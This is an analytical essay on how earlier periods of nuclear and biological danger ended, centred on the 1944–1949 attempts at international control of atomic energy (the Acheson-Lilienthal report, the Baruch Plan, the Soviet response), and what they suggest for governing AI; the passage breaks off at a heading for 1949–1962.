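# How earlier periods of acute technological danger ended, and what they suggest for AI

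## What counts as the end of a dangerous period

The United States built the first nuclear weapons in 1945 and the Soviet Union tested its own in 1949. For decades afterwards, the two states held arsenals that could have wrecked both countries within hours of an order. Both also ran large biological weapons programmes. No nuclear war followed. Historians still argue over whether the danger went away, whether governments learned to manage it, or whether disaster just happened not to occur. The argument has recently begun to interest people who expect advanced artificial intelligence (AI) to bring a comparable danger and want to know how such periods end.

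### Acute danger and exit

A period of acute danger is one in which the yearly chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe from some technology is unusually high. LessWrong's *Acute Risk Period* describes a broader term used in AI safety, which covers the whole stretch of history in which it is possible to destroy all of civilisation. That definition is too broad for historical work because it puts the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 in the same category as a quiet year in the 1990s. The yearly chance of catastrophe can distinguish the two in principle, but nobody can measure it, so judgements rest on indirect signs such as how many weapons are ready to fire, how long leaders have to decide, and what the rivals are quarrelling about.

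A dangerous period ends when the yearly chance of catastrophe falls and stays down. A run of years without a catastrophe is much weaker evidence of this than it looks. If the chance stays at 1 percent a year, the probability of getting through fifty years without a catastrophe is 0.99^50, or about 60 percent. If it stays at 0.1 percent, the probability is about 95 percent. Fifty years without a catastrophe therefore shift the odds towards the lower risk by a factor of only about 1.6. That figure doesn't yet allow for selection effects, the bias that arises because only survivors can do the counting.

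A useful test of whether a dangerous period has ended is whether the fall in risk holds for several decades. The philosopher Toby Ord sets a much higher bar in *The Precipice*, and *What is existential security* collects the relevant passages. He wants existential risk, meaning risk to humanity's whole long-term potential, to reach a level that is "low and stays low", a standard that nothing in nuclear history comes near. At a constant 1 percent per century, humanity would last another hundred centuries on average. If the risk instead shrank by a tenth each century (1 percent, 0.9, 0.81 and so on), the chance of never suffering the catastrophe would be slightly better than 90 percent. Ord's arithmetic shows why the durability of a low level matters as much as the level itself. Limits on weapons can lapse. New START, the treaty that capped American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired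 in February 2026 without a successor, according to Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026).

What counts as an end also depends on the kind of risk. The EA Forum entry *State vs. step risk* explains a distinction that the philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized. A state risk grows with the time spent in some condition, as the chance of an asteroid strike grows with every year of waiting. A step risk comes from moving into a new condition, and its size does not generally depend on how long the move takes. Two hostile countries with missiles on alert look mostly like a state risk, because each year adds to the total risk, so the dangerous period ends when they leave or change that condition. The entry gives AI as perhaps the clearest example of a step risk, in which case the period would end once humanity had come through the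 transition.

### Four outcomes

People have hoped for, or announced, the end of nuclear or biological danger in four quite different senses.

One way such a period could end is through common control. In the 1940s this was called "international control", and it meant placing atomic materials and plants under a body above individual states. The best-known version is the Baruch Plan, which the United States put to the United Nations in 1946. If such a scheme worked, it would address the source of the danger, since no government would own the plants needed to make bombs. But governments would have to trust a new institution with materials and plants they would never trust to each other.

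Renunciation requires less of states, which give up the weapon but keep their own laboratories and factories. That makes it easier to agree on, but it ends the dangerous period only if every state keeps its promise, and outsiders may have no good way to check.

Stabilisation reduces the pressures and accidents that could set off the weapons, which lowers the yearly chance of catastrophe, perhaps by a lot. It only partly ends the dangerous period, because the weapons remain in place.

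A dangerous period can also end because the political conflict behind it ends. Britain and France could each destroy the other's main cities, but neither government plans for an attack by the other because they have nothing to fight about. A political change like this can reduce the danger faster than any treaty. But it can also reverse quickly, and most of the old danger will return if the arsenals still exist.

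These outcomes overlap in practice. Better relations between rivals make treaties easier to reach, and a treaty may last even if relations worsen again. The distinction is still useful because the outcomes fail in different ways. For instance, a renunciation can fail through secret cheating, and a stabilised rivalry through a false alarm or a new weapon that upsets the balance.

### Why a nuclear bomb has a bottleneck

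A nuclear bomb works by fission. A neutron splits a heavy nucleus, releasing energy and more neutrons, which split other nuclei. Few materials can sustain this chain reaction. The main ones, called fissile materials, are uranium-235 and plutonium-239, and neither occurs in nature in a form ready for use in a bomb.

Natural uranium contains only about 0.7 percent uranium-235, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics* (2009). Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, a slightly heavier form of uranium with almost the same chemistry, so ordinary chemical methods cannot separate the two. Enrichment slowly raises the uranium-235 share to between 3.5 and 5 percent for a typical power reactor, and to 90 percent or more for a weapon of standard design. To produce plutonium, operators irradiate uranium in a reactor and then extract the plutonium from the spent fuel, which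 is chemically simpler but requires heavy shielding and remote handling.

The main obstacle to building the first uranium bomb was the plant needed to separate the uranium, not the bomb's design or the supply of ore. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) puts separation at about 60 percent of the budget of the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first bombs and that at its peak employed one in every thousand people in the country. Ord rates the simplest uranium bomb, which fires one piece of uranium into another down a gun barrel, as easy to design by comparison. By the end of the war the United States and Britain controlled about 90 percent of the world's high-grade uranium ore, but low-grade ore is too common for such a monopoly to last. The National Academies' *Nuclear Terrorism* (2024) finds that acquiring enough highly enriched uranium is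 still the most difficult step for terrorists trying to make an improvised bomb.

Anyone who can account for fissile material knows a good deal about who could build a weapon. This advantage has shrunk somewhat. Small teams got centrifuges working after the war, and Ord estimates that they are about fifty times as efficient as other enrichment methods. A commercial plant that enriches reactor fuel can also be reconfigured to produce bomb material. NTI's *Nuclear 101* describes the materials, technology and expertise of the whole nuclear fuel cycle as dual use, meaning that they have both peaceful and military uses.

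### Why a biological weapon does not

Biology has no equivalent of enriched uranium, because bacteria and viruses occur in nature and multiply. *Genome Editing Dilemma* contrasts nuclear material, which states can store under inspection, with biological material, which nobody can track unless it is already in a laboratory.

Biological weapons are still hard to build. Living agents mutate, die and become contaminated, especially when a team moves from a flask to a large tank, and much of the skill needed to prevent this is never written down. The Japanese group Aum Shinrikyo spent six years and about $10 million on anthrax and botulinum toxin and failed at every stage. But skill is a poor basis for a control system. Inspectors can't measure experience with fermenters the way they can weigh uranium, and most people who have that experience gained it making vaccines, enzymes or beer.

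Inspectors would also have many places to check. *Verifying the BWC* (Revill 2023), a primer on the Biological Weapons Convention, cites a count of 51 working laboratories at the highest level of biological containment. Including those under construction or planned, these laboratories are spread over 27 countries. About half are smaller than a tennis court. Many more laboratories operate at lower containment levels. An offensive programme would also look like ordinary research from outside, and Dutch diplomats pointed out in 1992 that no one should expect a sign at the gate to identify it.

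### Checking and deterring

Verification is how one party checks that another is keeping an agreement. Revill describes biological verification as collecting and analysing data by methods that all parties have accepted, then making a judgement. The judgement will often be political, because evidence of a violation tends to fall well short of what a criminal court would require. Revill adds that a verification system has to be intrusive enough to catch cheating without exposing legitimate military or commercial secrets. The military version of this problem is the transparency-security trade-off, in which access good enough to prove that a state is complying may also reveal targets to its rival.

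Safeguards are narrower. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) defines them as technical measures through which it tries to verify independently that states neither misuse nuclear facilities nor divert nuclear material from peaceful purposes. Safeguards make early discovery of such violations likely, but the Union of Concerned Scientists notes that each state is responsible for protecting its own material from thieves. Budgets give some idea of how differently governments have treated nuclear and biological technology. By Revill's figures, the IAEA had a regular budget of about $417 million for 2022, of which $164 million went to nuclear verification. The Biological Weapons Convention had a support unit of four people, and the unit and the treaty's meetings together cost about $2 million in 2023.

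Where states keep the weapons, they rely on deterrence, which means persuading an opponent that an attack would do it more harm than good. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, distinguishes deterrence by punishment, which threatens unbearable retaliation, from deterrence by denial, which convinces the opponent that the attack would fail. Nuclear powers have mainly used punishment to deter each other, since no defence has offered reliable protection against a large missile attack.

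A threat to retaliate is credible only if the state has a second-strike capability, meaning that enough of its weapons would survive a surprise attack to retaliate with devastating force. A state without one has a reason to fire early in a crisis, before it loses its weapons, and its rival, knowing this, has a reason to fire even earlier. When both sides have the capability, a condition called mutual vulnerability, this pressure to fire first eases. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) observe in *International Control of Powerful Technology* that the strategic value of nuclear arms also levels off once a state can be sure of striking back. Mutual vulnerability removes most of the reason for a deliberate attack but does not prevent a launch caused by a faulty radar or a misread order, so at best it counts as stabilisation.

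### Why people compare AI with these cases

Comparisons between AI and nuclear technology usually start from the scale of the possible harm. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) finds the resemblance in their consequences rather than their physics, since both are dual use and a failure of either might be impossible to undo. Governments make the comparison too. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, which criticizes the habit, quotes a US congressional commission that in 2024 recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" for advanced AI, and an energy secretary who called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Others want an IAEA for AI. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, adapt nuclear deterrence into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", under which rival states would hold back from a bid for AI dominance because each could sabotage the other's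 project. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) defends using the nuclear case as its main reference on three grounds: the stakes are comparable, no other field has so long a record of hostile great powers building checks they could both rely on, and AI researchers already know the concepts. The second ground is the strongest. The third is a reason to expect that readers will follow the comparison, but it doesn't show that the comparison is sound.

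### Arguing from a few cases

Zaidi and Dafoe, who study the attempts at international control between 1944 and 1951, acknowledge that they have only one case. A single large shock could have changed the outcome, so they advise against treating it as the main evidence. They look instead at the many decisions along the way: what officials believed, how they took in new information, and why some changed their minds. This approach seems right, and it means that one plan's failure doesn't establish that similar plans will fail.

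Ord points out that all five major powers of the Second World War tried to build an atomic bomb, which makes its development something of a natural experiment, but there was no similar set of parallel attempts to control it. Even for the bomb's development, Ord warns that the process was partly a matter of chance and might not turn out the same way again. He suggests reading the history as "a detailed account of another traveller's journey in a nearby land" and not as a map.

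We also can't know what would have happened otherwise. The claim that deterrence kept the peace implies that there would have been a war without it, which depends largely on what Soviet leaders wanted, and the record is thinnest on that question. Zaidi and Dafoe concentrate on the United States partly because historians have written so much less about the Soviet side, although new material appears regularly. Historians know about American hesitations almost week by week but often have to infer Soviet ones.

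Researchers can also draw different lessons from the same events, as *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) shows with the early efforts to keep fission research secret. Katja Grace concluded that the physicist Leo Szilard's campaign for secrecy had limited or ambiguous success but probably helped later censorship. Because Soviet spies had penetrated the Manhattan Project so thoroughly, Ord concluded that secrecy would not provide much extra time for work on AI safety. Zaidi and Dafoe thought secrecy could do harm by undermining deliberation and trust.

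Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, reviewed 43 studies that draw on nuclear history for lessons about AI. The studies cover the early years of a new technology, international security strategy, international institutions and agreements, and domestic safety regulation. Hatz's central finding is that much of this work does not depend on a close similarity between AI and nuclear weapons, which critics usually say is lacking, because the researchers are seldom looking for an institution to copy.

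Researchers who compare AI with earlier technologies often borrow concepts. Stafford and colleagues, for example, combined the logic of an arms race with that of a patent race. In their model, investment in safety can raise the total risk by encouraging competitors to deploy less mature systems sooner. Other studies draw warnings from the nuclear record. One takes the Soviet rejection of the Baruch Plan as evidence that rivals will not accept an arrangement that locks in one country's lead. Differences between the technologies can also be useful for this purpose, because they can show that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI. The history also widens the range of options that people are willing to discuss. Serious officials once proposed giving up a national monopoly on the most powerful weapon in existence, which makes it harder to dismiss a similar proposal for AI as naive.

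The studies of domestic regulation come closest to using a template. Several propose applying practices from nuclear power to AI, such as requiring a developer to show in advance that a risk stays below a set threshold. Hatz finds this group fairly optimistic.

Hatz's favourable verdict on the comparison should be discounted somewhat. The review covered only English-language works that discuss a nuclear case and make recommendations for AI, and researchers who thought the comparison worthless would rarely have written one. The review is therefore better evidence of how researchers use nuclear history than of whether their lessons are correct. Earlier studies tended to examine the 1940s, when the bomb was new or still only an idea, while recent ones more often examine inspection agencies and arms treaties. Hatz suspects that this shift reflects the speed of AI development, and that the most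 relevant comparison may change faster than researchers can study it.

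## Attempts to put atomic energy under international control, 1944 to 1949

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr argued for international control more than a year before the first bomb exploded. He met Winston Churchill in May 1944 and Franklin Roosevelt in August, and urged both men to tell the Soviet Union about the American project and open negotiations, because he expected an arms race otherwise. He gave no details of how control would work. Zaidi and Dafoe find that he achieved very little. Roosevelt came to suspect that Bohr was a security risk, and Churchill thought Bohr had come close to committing a serious crime.

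In September 1944 two senior American science officials, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, made a similar case in a memo to the secretary of war, Henry Stimson. They thought that other countries could catch up within four years and that the United States could not monopolize the raw materials. They proposed a free exchange of scientific information and inspection by an international body, with secrecy only for manufacturing and military details. In November 1945 Bush proposed first sharing the basic science, then starting inspections, and finally converting the American bombs to peaceful uses. The order of these steps later caused much of the disagreement. In December 1945 Stalin agreed to a United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, and the United States had to decide what to propose to it.

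### The Acheson-Lilienthal design

Secretary of State James Byrnes gave the task to a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, which passed most of it to five consultants. Their chairman, David Lilienthal, had run the Tennessee Valley Authority, a large public power agency. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of the Los Alamos bomb laboratory, taught the others the physics and did much of the drafting. In March 1946 they completed the most detailed American proposal of the period, which Atomic Archive's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* reproduces.

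The consultants first considered outlawing the bomb and leaving atomic energy under national control. But reactor fuel and bomb material come from much the same mines and plants, so a government that signed the ban could keep nearly everything it needed to break it. Other countries would have only its promise to rely on, and the bomb was well suited to surprise attack.

The consultants did not think that inspectors could make the ban work either. By one estimate, a single diffusion plant, one type of enrichment plant, would need 300 of them. Inspectors would have to check people of every rank as well as gauges, and keep track of where scientists and probably even students were working. The consultants expected Americans to find this as obnoxious as anyone else would. They also doubted that good scientists would take such jobs, and an inspector who had fallen behind on the science would not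 know what to look for. Most of all, they worried about rivalry. As long as governments ran their own plants, each would suspect the others of cheating, and that suspicion would give it a reason to start a secret programme. A writer in the IAEA's bulletin later restated their conclusion in modern terms, saying that protection would be incomplete even if every state renounced the bomb and accepted safeguards on its civilian plants.

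The Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed taking the dangerous work away from governments altogether. An international Atomic Development Authority would do all of it, and anyone else who did it would be breaking the rules whatever their reasons. In the report's words, it is "not the motive but the operation which is illegal". An inspector who found a national uranium mine would not have to work out where the ore was going, because the mine itself would be the violation. This was the cleverest idea in the plan, because it is easier to establish that a mine exists than to establish what a government intends to do with it.

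The idea could work only if the dangerous activities had clear limits, and the consultants argued that physics set them. Uranium is the only natural material that can sustain a chain reaction. Thorium can also yield bomb material, but only with a fair amount of uranium to start the process. Rich deposits of either occur only in special geological conditions, so surveyors would not have to search everywhere. The consultants claimed only that these limits would hold for a decade or two. They also thought that nobody could reproduce the sun's fusion reactions on earth in the foreseeable future. The United States tested a hydrogen bomb six years later, but hydrogen bombs use a fission explosion to start the fusion, so control of uranium would still have covered them.

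The Acheson-Lilienthal Report classed an activity as dangerous if it solved one of the three main problems of making a bomb: getting the raw material, producing enough fissile material of the right quality, and turning that into a weapon. Mining therefore counted as dangerous, even though it is an early step. So did enrichment, plutonium production and research on atomic explosives. Safe activities included using radioactive tracers in medicine and science and running small research reactors, which would produce too little fissile material to matter. Power reactors running on specially treated fuel were a marginal case. The report estimated that a state which seized the fuel from one of them would need two or three years to make a small number of weapons.

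Nations and private companies could do the safe work under licence. The consultants wanted this area to be as wide as possible because they thought a complete international monopoly would be hard to live under and would lose public support. But the safe work depended on the dangerous work for its fuel. The consultants calculated that every kilowatt from a safe reactor would require about one kilowatt from a dangerous one, so the Authority would have owned about half of a large atomic power industry.

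The Authority would own or lease the world's useful deposits of uranium and thorium, and would run the mines and refineries. It would take over the American plants at Oak Ridge, which enriched uranium, and Hanford, which made plutonium, and build similar plants elsewhere. It would lease treated fuel to licensed reactors, which would give its staff a reason to visit them. It would also research atomic explosives, since only the best-informed agency could tell when a new discovery had made a safe activity dangerous. The consultants expected this variety of work to attract able people who would never have joined a police force. They hoped that most inspection would be a by-product of mining, engineering and research, with systematic searches only for raw materials.

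### Plants as hostages

The Authority would have no significant military force, and its guards could offer only token resistance if a government sent troops into a plant on its territory. The Acheson-Lilienthal Report therefore proposed spreading the Authority's mines, stockpiles and plants among the nations so that no country held a decisive share. A government that seized the plants on its soil would gain no monopoly, because its rivals would know at once and could take over the plants on theirs. The report estimated that a government would need a year or more after a seizure to produce a militarily important number of bombs, provided that the Authority kept its stocks small and its plants hard to convert.

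This arrangement would have put enrichment plants and plutonium reactors into countries that had neither. Baruch later told the Commission that another country might need several years to build a bomb from nothing, but perhaps only twelve months after seizing a finished plant, or less if it had prepared in secret. The plan would therefore have shortened the warning period, but everyone could have seen it begin, whereas a programme built from nothing could stay hidden. That is probably a good trade if states fear a secret programme more than an open rush for the bomb. It is a poor one if they expect the whole system to break down within a few years, because several countries would then already have the plants they needed to build a bomb quickly.

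The consultants were less sure how to make the transition, which they divided into the periods before and after a charter. During the negotiations, the United States would release enough theory for other governments to understand the proposal. Seven senior Manhattan Project scientists had already sorted American secrets into those to release immediately, those to release eventually, and those to keep unless there was effective international control. According to the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, the talks would require facts from the first group and about a third of the second.

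The Authority would begin with raw materials, and weapons research could come late. As it took on each new job, every member would have to tell it everything relevant to that job. The American plants, laboratories and bombs would change hands on a schedule that the consultants left to diplomats. They thought the order of these steps might decide whether governments accepted the plan but would not affect whether it worked. They admitted that early disclosures might save a rival a year or so. They also assured American readers that the United States would stay in a favourable position if the scheme collapsed halfway, since its plants would still be on American soil. Soviet readers could see that the United States would have this advantage, so the schedule was the hardest part of the problem, and the plan left it to later bargaining.

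### The hope placed in denatured fuel

The special treatment for reactor fuel, called denaturing, meant mixing bomb material with another isotope, or form, of the same element. The mixture would still run a reactor but would not readily explode, and ordinary chemistry could not separate the isotopes, just as it cannot in natural uranium. Oppenheimer suggested the idea, and Time magazine called it the "heart & soul" of the report.

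The consultants, more careful than some of their readers, wrote that a state could remove the added isotope with a large technical effort, and that new discoveries might make denatured material usable in a bomb. But they still relied on denaturing to justify letting nations run power reactors. General Leslie Groves, who had directed the Manhattan Project, then called together a group of its leading experts to examine whether denaturing would work. Twelve of them, including Oppenheimer and one of the other consultants, signed the statement in the State Department's press release of 9 April 1946. They estimated that a state would need one to three years to build a separation plant and process enough material for a significant number of bombs, or only some months if it already had a plant. They therefore warned against counting on even a year's delay without good reason to believe that no such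 plant existed. They added that denaturing some materials would make a bomb much less effective but would not make one impossible.

Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the reliance on denaturing was misguided, and that people could plausibly have seen this at the time. Denaturing worked better for uranium, since fuel diluted with uranium-238 must be enriched again before it can be used in a normal bomb. Nobody found an equally dependable treatment for plutonium. The mistake did not ruin the central idea, because the Authority would have owned the dangerous plants anyway, but it undermined the part that was supposed to make the monopoly bearable. Without safe fuel, the Authority would have had to run or closely watch nearly all atomic power, which the consultants had warned against.

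### Baruch's changes and Gromyko's reply

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the American proposal, largely because Congress and conservatives would accept him. Baruch did not want to be a "messenger boy" for other people's report. *The Baruch Plan* (Baruch, 1946), his speech to the Commission on 14 June, kept the report's Authority, its control of dangerous activities and the distribution of plants among nations. He also played down denaturing, which he thought the public had overestimated.

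Baruch's largest change was to call for penalties fixed in advance, with no veto in atomic cases. His list of offences ran from possessing a bomb to interfering with the Authority's work. The consultants had relied on warning. They had suggested that the Security Council might oversee the Authority, but had not discussed what would happen if one of the Council's five permanent members cheated, since each could veto a decision to punish itself. They had taken a year's warning as enough time for other nations to prepare. Baruch, who said that "the bomb does not wait upon debate", took the same year as a reason to have the punishment ready.

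Acheson, the columnist Walter Lippmann and Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce, all argued at the time that the veto hardly mattered for punishing violations. If a great power broke the treaty, the others could respond as they saw fit, up to and including war, and a vote in New York would not stop them. This seems right. A veto over daily operations would have mattered, however, because a government could have used it to keep inspectors out of a particular region. Baruch's rhetoric blurred the two kinds of veto, and after he had told the American public how important the veto was, he had little room to compromise on it.

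Baruch was vaguer about the role of private industry. Zaidi and Dafoe read the plan as moving mining and refining from the Authority to private companies. In his speech, Baruch still wanted to bring the world's uranium and thorium under the Authority's "dominion", but he let the form of control depend on the deposit and asked for as little interference as possible with existing private and state arrangements. He also attached a broad condition to American disarmament, saying that before a country gave up a winning weapon, it needed a guarantee against gas and biological weapons as well, and perhaps against war itself.

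The consultants had already made control of raw materials the Authority's first job, so the early survey of those materials, which became the most disputed item, was not really Baruch's idea. But they had presented the rest of the schedule as negotiable. Baruch presented it as part of an American offer that also included guaranteed punishment for violations, which made a survey of Soviet territory look more threatening.

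Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied on 19 June with a draft convention. According to a cable from the Australian delegation to the United Nations, the signatories would promise not to use, make or keep atomic weapons, and would destroy all stocks within three months. One United Nations committee would organise the exchange of scientific information, and another would make sure states kept the agreement. Both would work under the Security Council, whose permanent members would keep their veto. Each state would punish violators under its own laws.

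This was close to the bare ban that the consultants had rejected. Papers Past's *Soviet's Proposal* records the Dutch delegate, Eelco van Kleffens, objecting in debate that thirty countries had signed the 1925 protocol against gas and bacterial weapons, yet all the major states had gone on researching them. By the end of July, Gromyko was denying that he relied on national governments alone to punish violations. According to the New Zealand Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control*, he told a private meeting that the Security Council could impose sanctions too. But he said that the importance of inspection was greatly exaggerated and that only cooperation among nations could guarantee control.

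### The order of concessions

Both governments said they wanted a world without atomic bombs, but they disagreed about which of them should take the first risk.

| Step | United States under the American plan | Soviet Union under the American plan | Under Gromyko's plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| During the talks | Explains the general theory, but not how to build plants or bombs, and goes on making bombs | Gives up nothing | Nobody gives up anything |
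| First step after ratification | Admits surveyors and shares its knowledge of raw materials, but keeps its bombs | Admits surveyors, who learn where its uranium is | The United States destroys its bombs within three months, and the Soviet Union has none to destroy |
| Middle steps | Shares production know-how and transfers its plants to the Authority | Transfers any plants it has built and receives some of the Authority's | Both exchange scientific information, and a committee watches for violations |
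| Last step | Stops making bombs, disposes of its stock and shares its weapons knowledge | Has no lawful way to build a bomb | No further step, and both keep their mines and plants |

Wallace put the Soviet objection better than Soviet diplomats did. He wrote to Truman in July that the Soviet Union had only two cards, American ignorance of its scientists' progress and of its uranium and thorium. The United States had a stockpile of bombs, working factories, long-range bombers and bases around half the globe. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would show both its cards at the start, and the Americans would then decide whether to continue. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto. *Pravda* had asked in June why the United States should go on making bombs through most of the process.

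Gromyko's sequence had the opposite fault, because the United States would have lost its main counterweight to the larger Soviet army within three months while the Soviet programme continued behind closed borders. Neither delegation seems to have appreciated, though, how little the United States would have given up by destroying its bombs or pausing production. It had only about seven bombs at the end of 1946, and Gromyko's plan did not touch the plants that could replace them. Hardly anyone in Washington knew how small the stock was, and Truman was visibly shocked when he learned the number in 1947.

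Information was harder to trade than bombs because it could not be taken back once disclosed. An American memorandum, later published by the State Department, warned that any disclosure would help other nations catch up sooner, and said that how much to reveal should depend on how strong the agreed safeguards were. Soviet officials could have made the same objection to a survey of their ore deposits, since a survey would have given American bomber crews better maps even if the talks then failed.

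### The Soviet shift on inspection and the December vote

Over the next six months, the Soviet government moved, at least in public, towards accepting inspection. Cables from the last three months of 1946 show this shift. The historian Sergey Radchenko obtained them from Stalin's personal papers, and his colleague David Holloway discusses them in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* (2020). Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* is therefore not quite fair to the Soviet record when it says that neither side budged an inch during those six months.

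On 12 October Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, a physicist advising the Soviet delegation, wrote to the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, and to Lavrentii Beria. He complained that the delegation was stuck in "passive defense" and looked weak because it seemed to oppose verification altogether. Just over two weeks later Stalin told an American journalist that strict international control was necessary. The next day Molotov attacked the Baruch Plan at the General Assembly as a device for keeping the American monopoly, and proposed a ban on atomic weapons as part of general arms reduction. When the Americans objected that he had said nothing about control, he asked Stalin on 7 November for permission to add permanent international control and special inspection bodies to the proposal, within the framework of the Security Council. Stalin agreed two days later, commenting only that inspection of arms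 reductions should be temporary and separate from the permanent inspection of atomic energy.

On 13 November the Commission resolved to report to the Security Council by the end of the year, and on 5 December Baruch submitted the conclusions he wanted in the report. Extracts held by the National Library of New Zealand show that, under these conclusions, no government could use a veto to block the control agency's work, obstruct inspection or escape punishment. At the end of December the Commission adopted the report by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The abstentions were enough to stop the plan, because it still had to pass the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

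Talks continued without much purpose. The Security Council asked for a second report in March 1947. By mid-1947 Oppenheimer himself was urging Baruch's successor to withdraw from the negotiations. In November 1948 Soviet officials were still drafting instructions on a proposal for national production quotas, which they considered useless without a ban on atomic weapons.

### Why the negotiations failed

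Stalin's plans are the simplest explanation. In August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke, he had started a crash programme to build the bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe write that he did not much fear atomic weapons or an arms race, thought he could catch up, and opposed foreign inspectors on Soviet soil. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb. Holloway likewise reads the care that Stalin and Molotov took over wording in the 1946 cables as an effort to deny the Americans a political advantage, not as evidence that they wanted or expected an agreement. Skobel'tsyn's letter supports this reading, since he argued from the weakness of the Soviet public position.

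The crash programme is strong evidence that Stalin wanted a bomb in the absence of an agreement. It is weaker evidence about what he would have done if offered a good one, because any government in his place might have continued its weapons work while it negotiated, as the United States did. Gromyko also recalled that Stalin understood Truman would not give up the bomb either. If that was part of Stalin's reasoning, the Soviet Union refused partly because it expected the United States to refuse.

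American officials saw no hurry. Their estimates of how long the American monopoly on the bomb would last varied widely. Bush and Conant had expected about four years. Lilienthal's consultants wrote that the situation would change profoundly within five to twenty years. From November 1945 Groves usually said twenty, and in 1948 he told magazine readers that Soviet industry used axle grease where Americans used fine lubricating oil. One American war plan assumed that the monopoly would probably last until 1956. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, a little under five years after Bush and Conant wrote their memo.

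Groves kept the reasoning behind his figure secret. He was trying to buy up the world's high-grade uranium, claimed in December 1945 to control 97 percent of output, and did not believe that Soviet engineers could exploit poor ores quickly. Bush, Conant and Leo Szilard disagreed, but secrecy rules kept them from pressing the point during the war, and afterwards the public gave Groves's view extra weight because he knew the secrets. Outsiders could have made a cruder check of whether the Soviet Union could afford a bomb. The researcher Carl Shulman later noted that the Soviet economy in 1946 was roughly fourteen times the total cost of the Manhattan Project, so a determined government could have paid for a similar project.

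Baruch and his associates thought their plan was the most the United States could safely offer. They could tolerate failing to reach a deal because they expected the country to dominate atomic weapons for decades anyway. They would have had more reason to bargain if they had expected a Soviet bomb in 1949. But an accurate forecast could instead have pushed American policy towards building weapons faster or striking first.

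Secrecy also damaged planning in ways unrelated to forecasts. In January 1946 American staff officers drew up a war plan that called for 196 bombs. Officials who imagined an arsenal of that size naturally thought they had a lot to lose by giving it up.

Domestic politics also made agreement harder. News of a Soviet spy ring in February 1946 turned the public and many officials against sharing anything. Congress was fighting over whether the military or civilians should run atomic energy at home, and scientists put much of their effort into that fight instead of examining the plans for international control. Public opinion was mixed. In surveys from September 1945, about 70 percent of Americans wanted to keep the secret of the bomb, but 90 percent thought the country could not keep it for long. A more skilful administration might have used the second belief to build support for international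 control. Truman's choice of Baruch helped the plan in Congress but hurt it everywhere else.

None of this would have been decisive if the two governments could have found a form of inspection that both could accept. The trade-off between transparency and security, for which Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman later built a general theory, was most severe here. American officers wanted enough access to be sure that no secret bomb project existed anywhere in a closed country that covered a sixth of the world's land. Such access would have given the American air force, the only one with atomic bombs, a list of targets, and might have weakened the Soviet regime at home. Skobel'tsyn expected the United States to control any such agency in practice, and the United States and its allies did dominate the United Nations. The ownership scheme would have reduced the number of inspectors needed inside factories,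 but the geological survey would still have been necessary. The scheme also required the Soviet government, which controlled every other mine in the country, to hand its uranium mines to foreigners.

### Whether a better offer could have succeeded

Zaidi and Dafoe judge that failure was overdetermined, meaning that it had more causes than were necessary to produce it. They doubt that clearer or better-informed policymaking would have led to an agreement. They list changes that might have, but these are deliberately unlikely ones, including a Soviet Union content with junior status, rough military equality between the powers, and leaders far more worried about the distant future. They also cite the historian Vladislav Zubok, who speculated that if Stalin had died in the autumn of 1945, his successors might have been more accommodating.

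The opposing case starts from the fact that nobody made the Soviet Union a balanced offer. The United States could have stopped making bombs while it negotiated. It could have matched the survey of Soviet ore with an early transfer of American material, or dropped the quarrel over the veto on punishment, which gained it almost nothing. An official American plan from December 1945 had allowed later stages to begin before earlier ones were complete, but Truman insisted on strict stages. When Stalin accepted the principle of inspection in November 1946, the Commission went ahead with its timetable. American negotiators could have asked where the inspectors might go and whether a veto would stop them. The answers might well have been disappointing, but the negotiators would have had a written Soviet position instead of having to guess at Soviet intentions.

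On balance, the pessimists have the stronger case about the full scheme. The Authority needed free access to Soviet territory and ownership of Soviet mines, and Stalin was very unlikely to grant either, however evenly the Americans arranged the stages. But calling the failure "overdetermined" suggests that the obstacles were independent, when in fact they reinforced each other. Stalin expected Truman to keep the bomb, Truman's officials expected Stalin to cheat, and each side's preparations confirmed the other's view. A smaller bargain, such as a halt to American production in return for limited visits to declared Soviet sites, would have tested those expectations without requiring either side to give up much. Neither government proposed one, so we can't know whether it would have worked.

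Some Americans and Britons wanted to impose international control on the Soviet Union if it refused to accept it, and to do so before the American atomic monopoly ended. In *If Russia Strikes* (1949), the military analyst George Eliot called for an ultimatum under which Moscow would accept the Baruch Plan or face atomic attacks on its nuclear facilities. Several generals favoured preventive war, as did the philosopher Bertrand Russell for a time. Zaidi and Dafoe attribute Truman's restraint to a war-weary public, the likelihood that the Soviet army would overrun Europe in reply, the small American arsenal and poor intelligence. The United States had 13 bombs at the end of 1947 and about 50 in 1948, and its planners did not know where the Soviet plants were. Overconfidence probably contributed too, since officials who expected the monopoly to last until the mid-1950s saw little reason to start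 a war in the 1940s.

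## From the Soviet bomb to the Cuban missile crisis, 1949 to 1962

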